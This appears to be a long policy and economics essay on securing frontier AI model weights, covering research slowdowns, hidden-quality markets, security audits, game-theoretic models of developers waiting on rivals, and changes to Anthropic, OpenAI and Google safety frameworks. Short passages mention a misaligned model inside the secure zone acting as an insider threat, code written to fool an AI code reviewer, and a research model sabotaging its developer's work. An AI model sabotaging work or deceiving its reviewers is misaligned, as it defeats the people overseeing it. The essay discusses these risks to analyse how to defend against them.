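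Automated approval can shorten the wait for new code. In 2025, Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, and to recheck small updates to changes that reviewers had already approved. It said that its stricter rules for code did not significantly slow engineering, though it gave no measurements. In the debugging example, cutting the extra wait from two hours to ten minutes would reduce the total delay for 20 attempts from 40 hours to just over three. However, an attacker could write code to fool an AI reviewer, a risk that the SL5 draft also raises. Human approval is therefore still worth the delay for code that can read the weights.

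Some security controls don't make researchers wait. Anthropic now adds digital signatures to all the text its models produce and receive internally, and has built a prototype that checks whether answers come from the intended weights. By January 2027 it also wants central records of all its critical AI development work, with AI models searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or other models. Detecting a theft is of little use once the weights have been copied, so monitoring works best with a bandwidth limit that slows copying enough for staff to intervene.

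AI agents could further reduce the delays to research by working inside the secure zone. Unlike staff, they don't need to leave it or carry phones. The SL5 draft lets models write and run experiments on the isolated network without full human review of the code, if the experiments run in confined environments outside the weight enclaves. The most capable model could stay in an enclave and send out a short plan for weaker models to carry out. Dean expects automation to make strict limits on staff access more practical, with the number of people who know a company's latest secrets falling from about 2,000 to 200 and then to about 100 during 2027.

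AI agents help least with experiments on the most valuable weights. Code that reads or changes those weights still has to be tested and signed, and agents might produce it faster than reviewers could check it. The agents also need supervision, because a misaligned or compromised model inside the secure zone poses an insider threat. Agents could still take over much of the research on smaller models, whose theft would do less harm.

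In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that raising security step by step would slow research less than a sudden government crackdown later. This is plausible, because a company that starts early can rewrite its tools gradually and correct bad designs before they stop important work. It can put off the full slowdown by building and testing the interfaces for restricted access now, then tightening the limits when its models become more dangerous.

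If a company tightens limits on access to weights before researchers have the tools to work within them, staff will ask for exceptions. In May 2025, when its ASL-3 protections had just taken effect, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls among its next steps. An exception can save a researcher days of work, but it may also give a thief a way around the control.

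## Why customers cannot see or reward weight security

A developer could accept slower research more easily if customers paid extra for better protection. Customers can compare models on quality and price in an afternoon, and they soon learn which requests a model refuses. But using a model doesn't show them whether a foreign intelligence service could copy its weights, because its answers are the same however well the developer protects the weights.

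### Markets with hidden quality

In the standard economic account, sellers of good products leave the market when buyers can't tell good products from bad. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of used cars, where the owner knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon") and the buyer doesn't. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) illustrates the problem with numbers. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only bad cars remain, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

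Akerlof showed that such a market can even disappear. In his model, the quality of cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than it costs, so nobody trades.

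Anderson used the argument to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. In a later survey, Anderson and Moore wrote that most software users can't tell good security from bad, so developers get no reward for strengthening their code.

### How far the argument fits AI models

In Akerlof's model, the seller knows the car's true quality. A developer knows more than its customers about its defences, such as how many employees can read the weights, but it may not know whether those defences would stop an attack by a state. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) rejects Anderson's comparison because, it argues, sellers of security are as ill-informed as buyers. The post cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely.

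This objection is about half right for AI developers. Anthropic knew enough about its own security to admit that it could not stop the most capable state attackers. But a developer that had implemented every measure in RAND's SL4 could not be sure that the measures worked, and would find it hard to advertise its security honestly. Its customers would then have even less information than Akerlof's car buyers.

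The argument fits prices less well. Car buyers offer less because they worry about hidden faults, whereas AI customers probably offer the same price however well a developer guards its weights. Developers with good security therefore stay in the market, unlike sellers of good cars, but they have less reason to spend money on security. Suppose one of two rivals hires the team of 100 specialists that RAND recommends for SL4, at the assumed cost of $50 million a year. With ten million subscribers, it would need an extra $5 a year from each to cover the cost. Some subscribers might gladly pay that, but the other company could claim to be just as secure and save the money.

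*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent checks on AI developers, describes the same danger. Responsible developers bear higher costs, while less careful ones can make similar claims more cheaply.

Akerlof also listed remedies, including brand names and guarantees. Brand names work because disappointed customers stop buying, but an AI customer may never learn that someone has stolen the weights. Guarantees work by making the seller bear the risk. In Anderson's example of cash machines, American banks had to prove a customer wrong when the customer disputed a withdrawal, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof fell on the customer. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered much more fraud, although they spent more on security. But a guarantee against weight theft would be hard to write, because most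 customers would have no loss to claim for.

One trustworthy test of an AI developer's security could inform all of its customers, because they depend on largely the same defences. Car dealers have a harder problem because each used car is unique, which is why a correspondent quoted by Leichter (2007) in *interesting paper on the economics of security* objected to comparing security products with used cars. The test result would not stay valid for long, though. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks.

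### Why customers would pay little even if they could see

Even if a perfect public rating of weight security existed, a hospital choosing a model to summarise patient records would not become noticeably safer by paying more for a better-protected one. If a spy later copied the model's weights, the hospital's service would keep working and its records would still be private. The hospital would worry far more about a leak of the records. Criminals might use the stolen model to attack hospitals, but they could attack this one whichever developer it had chosen.

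Anderson reports a similar observation by the economist Hal Varian that computer users might happily spend $100 on software that protects them from attack, but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft.

Customers that have fine-tuned a model on confidential documents have a more direct interest in weight security, because the fine-tuned weights may reveal some of what the documents contain. An intruder who can reach the weights might also reach customer data. OpenAI uses one security programme to protect model weights, training data and customer data, so customers who insist on privacy indirectly pay for some weight security.

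This overlap covers some controls much better than others. Login keys and monitoring protect both kinds of data. Confidential computing could also attract customers, because the sealed area of a chip can hide their text as well as the weights from the cloud provider's staff. A cap on outbound data, one of the main controls in SL4, does much less for customers. One customer's records may be small enough to get out under a cap that would delay the theft of a huge weight file for years, and customers would notice the cap only if it made the service worse. Their concern for privacy therefore gives developers little reason to adopt such a cap.

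### What ISO 27001 and SOC 2 certify

Business customers often ask suppliers for security certificates. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes the company's security programme as aligned with ISO 27001 and supported by SOC 2 Type II evaluations. Both are useful evidence that a company manages security in an orderly way, but neither shows that it can stop a state from stealing its model weights.

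ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. ISO/IEC (2022) describe its requirements as generic and suitable for organisations of any type or size. Each organisation has to assess its risks and treat them to suit its own needs. According to *ISO/IEC 27001:2022*, an overview by the American standards institute ANSI, senior managers must also review the system at planned intervals and correct failures to meet the standard. An outside body then certifies that the organisation does all this. A developer could list theft by a foreign agency as a risk, decide it can't reduce this risk much further for now, record the decision and still meet the standard.

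SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a company that provides a service to others. The auditor uses the criteria in *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A report can cover one or more of the five subjects in that title. A Type 1 report assesses whether the company has designed suitable controls, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period of time.

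The auditor judges the controls mainly by the developer's promises to customers in contracts, service agreements and public statements. The auditor can therefore check a promise to encrypt customers' files, but has no reason to test whether the developer can keep a foreign intelligence service away from its weights unless it has promised customers that. AICPA also provides more detailed "points of focus", but the auditor doesn't have to assess each one.

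A SOC 2 report may also leave out the places where a thief would look for the weights. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), it generally covers a system that provides a service, so a research cluster could fall outside it. The company can also choose to exclude its subcontractors' controls, so a report on a developer that rents servers might not cover the cloud provider's guards and technicians. The report is meant only for the company and others who know the system well, such as customers, business partners and regulators, which makes it difficult to compare developers publicly.

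Anderson's history of government evaluations gives a further reason to doubt audits that the seller pays for. Under the American Orange Book scheme, the government tested products it intended to use itself. Under the later Common Criteria, the seller paid a commercial laboratory and could look for the most lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the results unsatisfactory in all of them. Developers also hire their own SOC 2 auditors, so they face a similar temptation, although this doesn't show that any particular audit was lax.

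OpenAI can hold these certificates and still be at or just below SL3, as Faisal reports. OpenAI also lists penetration tests and simulated attacks, which are much closer to what a worried buyer would need, but its framework doesn't include the results. A certificate based on *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would be more informative because the standard's requirements start from a named class of attacker, but the standard is still incomplete.

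### Secrecy about controls

Developers have good reasons not to publish the missing details. Anthropic removed parts of its Frontier Safety Roadmap to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. A thief who knew how much outgoing data triggers an alarm could stay just below that amount. Even the name of a monitoring product would help a thief, who could then look for flaws in it.

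Security experts have long distrusted secrecy as a defence. Anderson traces the debate to two papers Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. The usual lesson is that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows its design. This is a good reason not to depend on secrecy, but a company can still keep its alarm settings private.

The same secrecy also protects companies with weak security from criticism. A redacted sentence might describe an excellent control or admit that the company doesn't have one. Customers can't tell which, and rivals can't copy the control if it exists. All of Anthropic's full-time employees can see the full roadmap, so a foreign intelligence service that had recruited one of them could probably read the redacted text. The redactions therefore hide information from criminals and customers more effectively than from the most capable spies.

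Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors read the confidential material and publish only their conclusions and how much confidence these deserve. A company's RAND security level and the date of its last test would help buyers a great deal without revealing much to thieves. But the two highest of the proposal's four assurance levels, at which auditors could increasingly rule out deception by the company, are not yet feasible. One difficulty is that an important event, such as somebody carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, may leave little trace. Each auditor with deep access would also be another person a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit.

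### Practices that rivals did copy

Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's other safety measures. In a February review of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the original, and that some companies had introduced filters like its own against biological-weapons requests. The review mentions no company that copied its protection of weights. Anthropic has an interest in appearing influential, and it might not know what rivals do inside their data centres. If it doesn't know, that would support the idea that companies copy what they can see.

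Anyone can read a published framework. Filters are also fairly easy to check, because a researcher can send a dangerous question to several models and compare the responses. Customers had little reason to demand these filters, which can block harmless questions from biologists. The filters spread anyway, which suggests that a practice can catch on without customer demand if researchers, journalists and governments can see which developers lack it.

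Cost could explain part of the same pattern. Anthropic said it had introduced its ASL-3 protections at reasonable cost, but that the higher levels might be impossible without collective action. The best way to separate the effect of cost from that of invisibility is to look at cheap controls that customers can't see. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe using one such control, approval by several people, so invisibility alone evidently doesn't stop a control from spreading. It probably matters more for expensive controls, because a company has a stronger need to earn the money back.

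### Buyers and backers who can demand evidence

Government and defence buyers are the clearest exception. They may care about model theft for national security reasons, and some employ people who know how foreign intelligence services work. They can also refuse to buy without an inspection. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI services, with particularly strong rules for health and defence. This would help, but a contract might cover only the system the government uses and leave out the developer's newest model on a research cluster. Some developers also don't sell to governments, and Brundage and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence as a company that doesn't prioritise releasing products.

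Cloud partners can inspect their own buildings and servers, so they know much more than an ordinary customer, but they may not know how many of the developer's employees can access the weights. They also earn money by renting out computing power, and a partner that insisted on costly controls could lose the contract to a less demanding competitor.

Insurers would have a reason to check security if they had to pay for a theft. But Brundage and colleagues say some insurers are excluding harm from AI because the risks are new, poorly understood and potentially catastrophic. They expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the deeper uncertainties of developing frontier models. Anderson and Moore add that attacks on different policyholders can be correlated. A single flaw in common software could lead to many claims at once. If weights are stolen, the victims might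 never be able to trace their losses to the theft, so the insurer might face no claim and have little reason to ask how the weights are protected.

Investors have a stronger interest in weight security than customers do, because a thief could give a competitor the product they paid to develop. They can ask for confidential evidence of security before they invest, and a large investor could make better security a condition. But investors may also want the company to move fast. Anderson argues that in markets where early leaders attract and keep most customers, it can be rational to release a product first and fix its security later. Investors who see AI as such a market might accept a considerable risk of theft for an earlier release.

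## Why a developer gains little by securing its weights first

Investors and managers who worry about theft mostly think of their own company's loss. If a model is stolen, its developer may lose its lead and some of its customers. Other people may suffer far more if the thief uses the model for cyberattacks or to help someone make a biological weapon, but the developer doesn't pay for most of that harm. A developer that weighs the price of security only against its own loss will therefore spend less on security than the public would want, even if its managers calculate both correctly.

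Economists have measured a similar gap for car theft. LoJack is a hidden device that helps the police find a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so each device also protects other people's cars. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) cites a study by Ayres and Levitt, which found that in high-crime areas one more device brought society up to 15 times what it cost, but the owners who paid for the devices got less than 10% of the total benefit. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for model weights. The developer's share could well be larger, because its lead is worth a lot of money.

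This gap explains why a developer might spend too little on security. A developer might also wait for its rivals to spend first, because a thief can choose among several companies.

### Protection set by the least secure developer

Suppose five developers have equally good models, and a thief wants to steal one for cyberattacks. Four of the developers have excellent security and the fifth is careless. The thief steals the fifth developer's model, which works just as well, so the money the other four spent on security does little to protect the public.

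Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, used the term "weakest-link rule" for cases where a group's protection equals the smallest contribution any member makes, as with a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a shared good add up.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the rule to computer systems. In his model, each party bears the cost of its own effort and benefits if the system works, and the chance that it works depends on the lowest effort. Each party matches the others until further effort is no longer worth the cost, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everyone. If three developers were willing to spend 10, 8 and 3, the common level would be 3 at most, and the first would gain nothing by spending more. A fourth developer willing to spend only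 1 would lower the level to 1. Varian concludes that such systems become less reliable as the number of parties grows, so the problem gets worse as more companies approach the frontier.

But the weakest-link rule doesn't by itself lead to much free riding. A member that cuts its own contribution can lower its own protection, whereas when contributions add up, it can save money and rely on everyone else. Hirshleifer found that this makes underspending a much smaller problem, and experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) strongly confirmed it. Varian adds that if parties move in turn and can see each other's choices, they reach the highest level that the least motivated party will accept. A developer that publicly protected its weights first might then lead the others to strengthen theirs.

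These hopeful results don't apply well to AI developers. The parties Varian describes bear all the harm when the system fails, whereas most victims of a stolen model would be outsiders. Developers also can't easily see how well their rivals protect their weights. And among developers, a theft mainly hurts the one that loses the model, so each has a reason to steer thieves toward the others.

### A game with two developers

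A game with invented numbers shows when a developer benefits from securing its weights first. Two equally advanced developers each choose weak or strong security, and strong security costs 2. A thief wants to steal one model. If both developers choose weak security, the thief picks one at random. If only one does, the thief robs that one. If both choose strong security, the thief gives up.

The table gives the average cost to one developer, including what it spends on security. In the last column, a theft from one developer also adds 2 to the other developer's costs, for instance because the thief starts competing with both.

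| This developer | Its rival | Theft costs the victim 3 | Theft costs the victim 1.5 | Theft costs the victim 3 and the other developer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Weak | Strong | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Strong | Strong | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the column where a theft costs the victim 3, two weakly protected developers each have an even chance of losing 3, an average loss of 1.5. Securing its weights would cost either developer 2 for certain, so neither goes first. Once one does, the other becomes the thief's only target and would lose 3, so it makes sense for that developer to pay 2.

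If a theft causes a loss of only 1.5, even following isn't worthwhile, because security costs 2. In general, following is worthwhile when the loss is greater than the cost of security, and going first is worthwhile only when the loss is more than twice that cost.

With more developers, the first one gains even less. Kunreuther and Heal describe a burglar who picks at random among *n* identical houses, so each has a 1 in *n* chance of a break-in. When one owner installs an alarm and puts up a sign, the chance for each of the others rises to 1 in *n* − 1. This can start a chain reaction. Suppose there are five developers, strong security still costs 2 and a theft costs the victim 9. While all five have weak security, each loses 1.8 on average, so none will pay 2 to prevent it. If one of them secures its weights for some other reason, the average loss for each of the remaining four rises to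 2.25, and each would gain by following. But if a theft costs only 3, no developer has a financial reason to act until the other four have.

Kunreuther and Heal note that if homeowners connect their alarms silently to the police station instead of putting up a sign, burglars can't tell which houses have alarms, so an alarm no longer makes a break-in at its owner's house less likely. A developer that keeps its defences secret may also lose some of their deterrent effect. A skilled thief can still discover the defences by probing the network, but rivals may never learn that they have become easier targets.

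Suppose each theft in this game also does 10 units of damage to the public. If both developers have weak security, the total loss to society is 13. If only one has strong security, the total rises to 15, because the thief robs the other developer and the security adds 2. The total falls, to 4, only when the second developer also has strong security. But the developers would together spend 4 on security to avoid losing 3, so they have no selfish reason to agree to it.

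The developers do have a reason to act together in the last column, where a theft hurts both companies. Acting together would cost each of them 2, compared with 2.5 if neither acted. But going first is even less attractive than before, because the developer would pay for security and still face the new competitor.

Kunreuther and Heal describe the same problem among airlines, which can screen their own passengers' bags but still load bags from other airlines' flights. In their example, screening costs 185. An airline whose rival screens has a total expected cost of 185 if it screens too and 200 if it doesn't. If the rival doesn't screen, the figures are 285 and 280, so the airline saves money by not screening. They suggest that a regulation, or an industry association with rules for its members, could get all the airlines to screen.

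This argument assumes that the thief stops after one model, which may be wrong for a state. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, so one of them could try every leading developer. If it steals from every company with weak security, each of them loses 3 whatever its rivals do, so each should pay 2 for security immediately. The case for waiting is therefore stronger when the thief needs only one good model than when an intelligence service wants them all.

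### When one developer is far ahead

A thief may want the best model badly enough to ignore an easier target. If the thief always robs the leader when both developers are poorly protected, the leader loses 3 and should spend 2 to prevent it, without waiting for its rival. With these numbers, securing its weights first is worthwhile for the leader if the thief would choose it more than two-thirds of the time. Once the leader is secure, the thief may settle for the second-best model, which gives the rival a reason to secure its weights too.

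But the leader gains less if strong security sometimes fails. If it only halves the risk, it saves the leader 1.5 and still costs 2. Varian's analysis of attackers suggests that this is a real concern. He compares the ratio of the defender's costs to its potential loss with the ratio of the attacker's costs to its potential gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, it needs to do only enough to deter the attacker. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the attacker keeps trying and the defender has to do everything it can. A state that has already paid for its hacking tools and badly wants the leading model probably has the lower ratio, so the leader may also have to spend the most on security.

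A developer's lead also has to last until the protection is in place. Special hardware and rooms for SL4 may take years, while Dean assumed a lead of roughly six months over Chinese developers. Several competitors could catch up with a company before the equipment it ordered arrives.

### Anthropic's promises from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that first planned to lead on security and later made its strongest measures depend on others. In a September 2023 policy, it promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic later said it had hoped rivals would copy the policy in a "race to the top". It had also expected that it probably could not meet the policy's most demanding levels alone, and had hoped governments would be ready to help by the time those levels applied.

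According to GovAI, the first version of the promise already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, broadened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also put significant effort into making the case for US government action.

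In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still firmly promised that before training or deploying a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, it would have at least enough security to stop a state from stealing the weights. The promise had no date, but apart from the general exception, it did not depend on what rivals had built. Anthropic described the policy's safeguards as achievable with enough investment and advance planning. If a model needed ASL-3 security before that security was ready, the company would use temporary measures that were equally safe or, if it could not, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable.

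The same version, which took effect on 14 May 2025, weakened the ASL-3 standard shortly before Anthropic activated it. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded every insider working for a state, and also "sophisticated" insiders who had or could request access to the weights and were therefore best placed to steal them. The standard still covered employees without such access.

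Anthropic gave reasons unrelated to competitors in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company argues that the main biological danger comes from many people using a model without safeguards. It thinks this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore add little risk. For models that automate AI research, Anthropic was mainly worried that the model itself would sabotage the company's work.

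The first argument is incomplete, because one employee could publish the weights and give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic may still be right that this is unlikely. The timing suggests another explanation, that the company adjusted the standard to fit the security it had, but the published reasons aren't enough to show whether it did.

The change is also relevant to the dispute over technicians at Amazon and Google, though it doesn't settle that dispute. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access to the systems, which could include a cloud provider's staff. But its explanation of the change mentions only the small number of "employees" who might be capable of theft.

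### Version 3.0 and the change of baseline

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, turned the promise about state attackers into a recommendation. Anthropic now recommends that every frontier developer have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which is much the same threshold as before. It recommends the same for models that could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

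Anthropic's plans for itself are less demanding than the industry-wide recommendations, which it says it cannot commit to on its own. It will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and pursue the security research and monitoring in its roadmap.

The main reason Anthropic gave is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all acted but no one gains by acting alone. If one developer paused to add safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

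In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic also blamed a political climate in which governments had acted slowly, and tests of dangerous capabilities that were too ambiguous to persuade others that a model had crossed a threshold. The company could have kept its old promise in name by defining the higher security levels loosely, but decided that this would defeat the purpose.

This argument differs from the two-developer game, in which the first developer to secure its weights gains little because the thief goes elsewhere. Anthropic's main worry is that it would fall behind during a pause. That is a good reason to drop a promise to pause, but a weaker one to drop a promise to build strong security, because a company can order chips and prepare a protected site while it keeps training models. Anthropic also cites RAND's judgement that SL5 is not currently possible to show how hard the higher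 levels are. But the level it moved into the recommendations is SL4, which Thiergart thinks companies can reach without government coordination.

GovAI describes the effect as a change of baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if competitors did not match it. Under the new one, it starts lower and will add stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Existing protections stayed in place, so the change affects only future security.

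The GovAI reviewers disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If Anthropic had left the promise to pause in its policy and then used the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. The reviewers preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

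They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent. They also argue that a company which blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment for its safety goals, whatever its rivals did. This suggestion suits weight security particularly well, because such a promise would cost money but would not force the company to stop development.

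### Commitments that depend on competitors

Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, lists what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations. It will delay its own work as needed until it has that argument or no longer has a significant lead.
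- **All close competitors are safe.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. It will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its own work until it can.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could match it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

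The first two commitments closely match the game. Under them, a developer secures its weights if it is far ahead or if all its rivals are already secure. Neither commitment applies when several developers are close together and at least one has weak security. In that case, the game predicts that no developer will improve its security.

Zvi Mowshowitz made the same criticism of version 3.0 in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought the most likely scenario was that Anthropic would have no significant lead and a strong competitor would have worse safety measures. Anthropic has since added that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, without promising to do so.

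Mowshowitz also objects more broadly that Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument for safety is strong enough, and that it has dropped the preparations that would keep it practically able to pause. He calls the policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. He expects commitments to weaken across the industry, because rivals will no longer feel pressure from a company that unilaterally holds itself to a higher standard. He welcomes the recommendation of SL4 and of protection against insiders up to the chief executive.

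The commitments have a further weakness for weight security because they depend on evidence about rivals' defences. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. The second commitment also concerns a competitor's overall safety, so Anthropic could respond to a rival's better weight security by improving its own safeguards against misuse. Matching a rival's SL4 might require Anthropic to delay its models for a year or more while it built the necessary facilities, which would give it a strong incentive to find the rival's evidence unconvincing.

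### How OpenAI and Google treat their rivals' security

OpenAI's clause on rivals with weaker safeguards, described earlier, resembles Anthropic's older approach. It starts from a set of requirements and lets OpenAI relax them, as long as the company stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that OpenAI would first "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. The clause may change in the rewrite that Axios reported.

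The clause is easier to apply to filters than to weight security. OpenAI can send dangerous questions to a rival's released model and see which ones it answers, but it can't inspect the rival's data centre. If OpenAI somehow learned that the rival was at SL2, it could in principle drop from a planned SL4 to SL3 and still be more protective than the rival. Whether that increased the overall risk would depend on whether thieves considered the rival's model a good substitute.

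Google comes closest to stating the weakest-link argument outright. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem and said that one developer's measures are worth much less to society if the rest of the field doesn't apply them. It also warned that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In September 2025, it reworded the passage and described the protocols as its own approach. The overview of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) omits the warning but still says that Google's measures would effectively reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

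The new wording may make little difference, because Google can still accept a lower level of security if it matches what others apply to similar models. Google's argument is much weaker for a company that is clearly ahead. It also concerns only the benefit to society, and by securing its weights Google would still avoid its own loss from a theft even if no other company improved its security.

If all three companies had similar models and were at SL3, each could stay there without breaking its policy on competitors. Anthropic would have no lead to protect and no safer competitors to match, OpenAI has not committed to a RAND level, and Google's security would already equal that of its rivals. If one of them then moved to SL4, the others' published policies would give it little assurance that they would follow. Google would be free to stay at SL3 if the third company did, and Anthropic would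 have to try to follow only if the cost was comparable.

### Protecting a lead as a private reward

The strongest argument against waiting is that a developer wants to avoid being the easiest target. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, analysed a "weakest-target" game in which the attacker always succeeds against the least protected player and leaves everyone else unharmed. For almost all values they considered, players spent more on security than was best for the group.

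Each player wants to be slightly safer than the least protected one. If everyone spends 1, a player can escape the attack by spending 1.1, which gives the others a reason to spend 1.2. Eventually the spending exceeds the loss it is meant to prevent, and someone does better by giving up, so no fixed level of spending is stable. The group would spend least by leaving one player undefended, or setting up a decoy computer, while the rest spent almost nothing.

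Leaving one developer undefended would be a bad solution for model weights, because a theft from any developer harms the public. A race among developers to avoid being the easiest target would therefore benefit the public, even if the developers thought they were spending too much on security.

The two games give such different results because their steps differ in size. Grossklags and colleagues let players improve their security a little at a time, while the two developers could only make one expensive purchase. Real developers face both situations. They can require a second person's approval or tighten a data limit fairly cheaply, and each such step might persuade a criminal to try another company, but SL4 requires a large purchase of special hardware and rooms. We would therefore expect developers to compete over cheap controls and stop short of SL4, which is roughly what they have done.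 But construction time would produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that developers are waiting for each other.

Developers have also improved their security without waiting for rivals. OpenAI tightened its secrecy in 2025 amid fears that competitors would steal its technology. Anthropic built its prototype of a highly secure research environment after it had stopped promising SL4-like security on its own. Neither step would make much sense if going first brought no benefit. But both steps cost far less than a full move to SL4, so they don't show that the benefit to the developer is large enough to justify one.

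The benefit of securing weights first should grow as models take over AI research. A thief could use such a model to develop better ones, and the victim could lose a lead that was about to widen quickly. In the two-developer game, securing first is worthwhile once the loss from a theft exceeds 4, twice the cost of strong security. A company close to automating its research might easily expect a loss that large. A longer lead also justifies a greater slowdown, as the break-even calculation for research speed showed.

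A developer in that position would still have to order its equipment well in advance, when its models may be no better than its rivals' and it has the least reason to go first.

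## How open-weight releases and distillation lower the perceived value of protection

A developer that orders secure chips today will use them for models it has not yet trained, each of which will probably lead the field only for a while. In late 2026, anyone could download a model about as capable as the best product on sale three months earlier. Competitors can also train their own models on a leading model's answers. Even a developer that guards its weights perfectly may therefore delay its rivals by only a few months, which makes expensive protection look like a poor investment.

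### The case for discounting protection

Suppose a developer spends years and a great deal of money to reach SL4, and accepts slower research afterwards. Foreign spies can no longer steal its new model. Three months after the release, another company publishes an open-weight model of similar quality, which the spies can download for free, as can criminals who could never have stolen the original. The developer's security has delayed the spies' access to a model of that quality by three months, or less if a rival was distilling the developer's model in the meantime.

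The same reasoning applies to public safety. If a model can help someone attack a hospital's computers, keeping its weights secret only delays attackers from getting a similar one. A government might do more good by helping the hospital fix its software.

An internal Google memo that leaked in 2023 claimed that leading AI companies had "no moat". In *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper on national AI policy, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) take this to mean that nothing fundamental stops one company from overtaking another. The memo was about competition, not theft, but a company whose advantage won't last also loses less if someone steals its weights.

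No frontier developer seems to have publicly given open-weight models or distillation as a reason to protect its own weights less. We can only infer that they influence spending on security, but the inference is reasonable because Google's framework has a clause that lets the company match the security of similar models. Open weights have no protection because anyone can download them, so once an open-weight model is as capable as Google's, the clause could justify almost any level of security.

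OpenAI and Anthropic improved their security without waiting for rivals, which suggests that they did not consider their lead worthless. Doubts about the value of a lead are more likely to affect decisions about the expensive controls in SL4, which take years to produce benefits.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026). He compared models using an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was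 177 days behind closed models.

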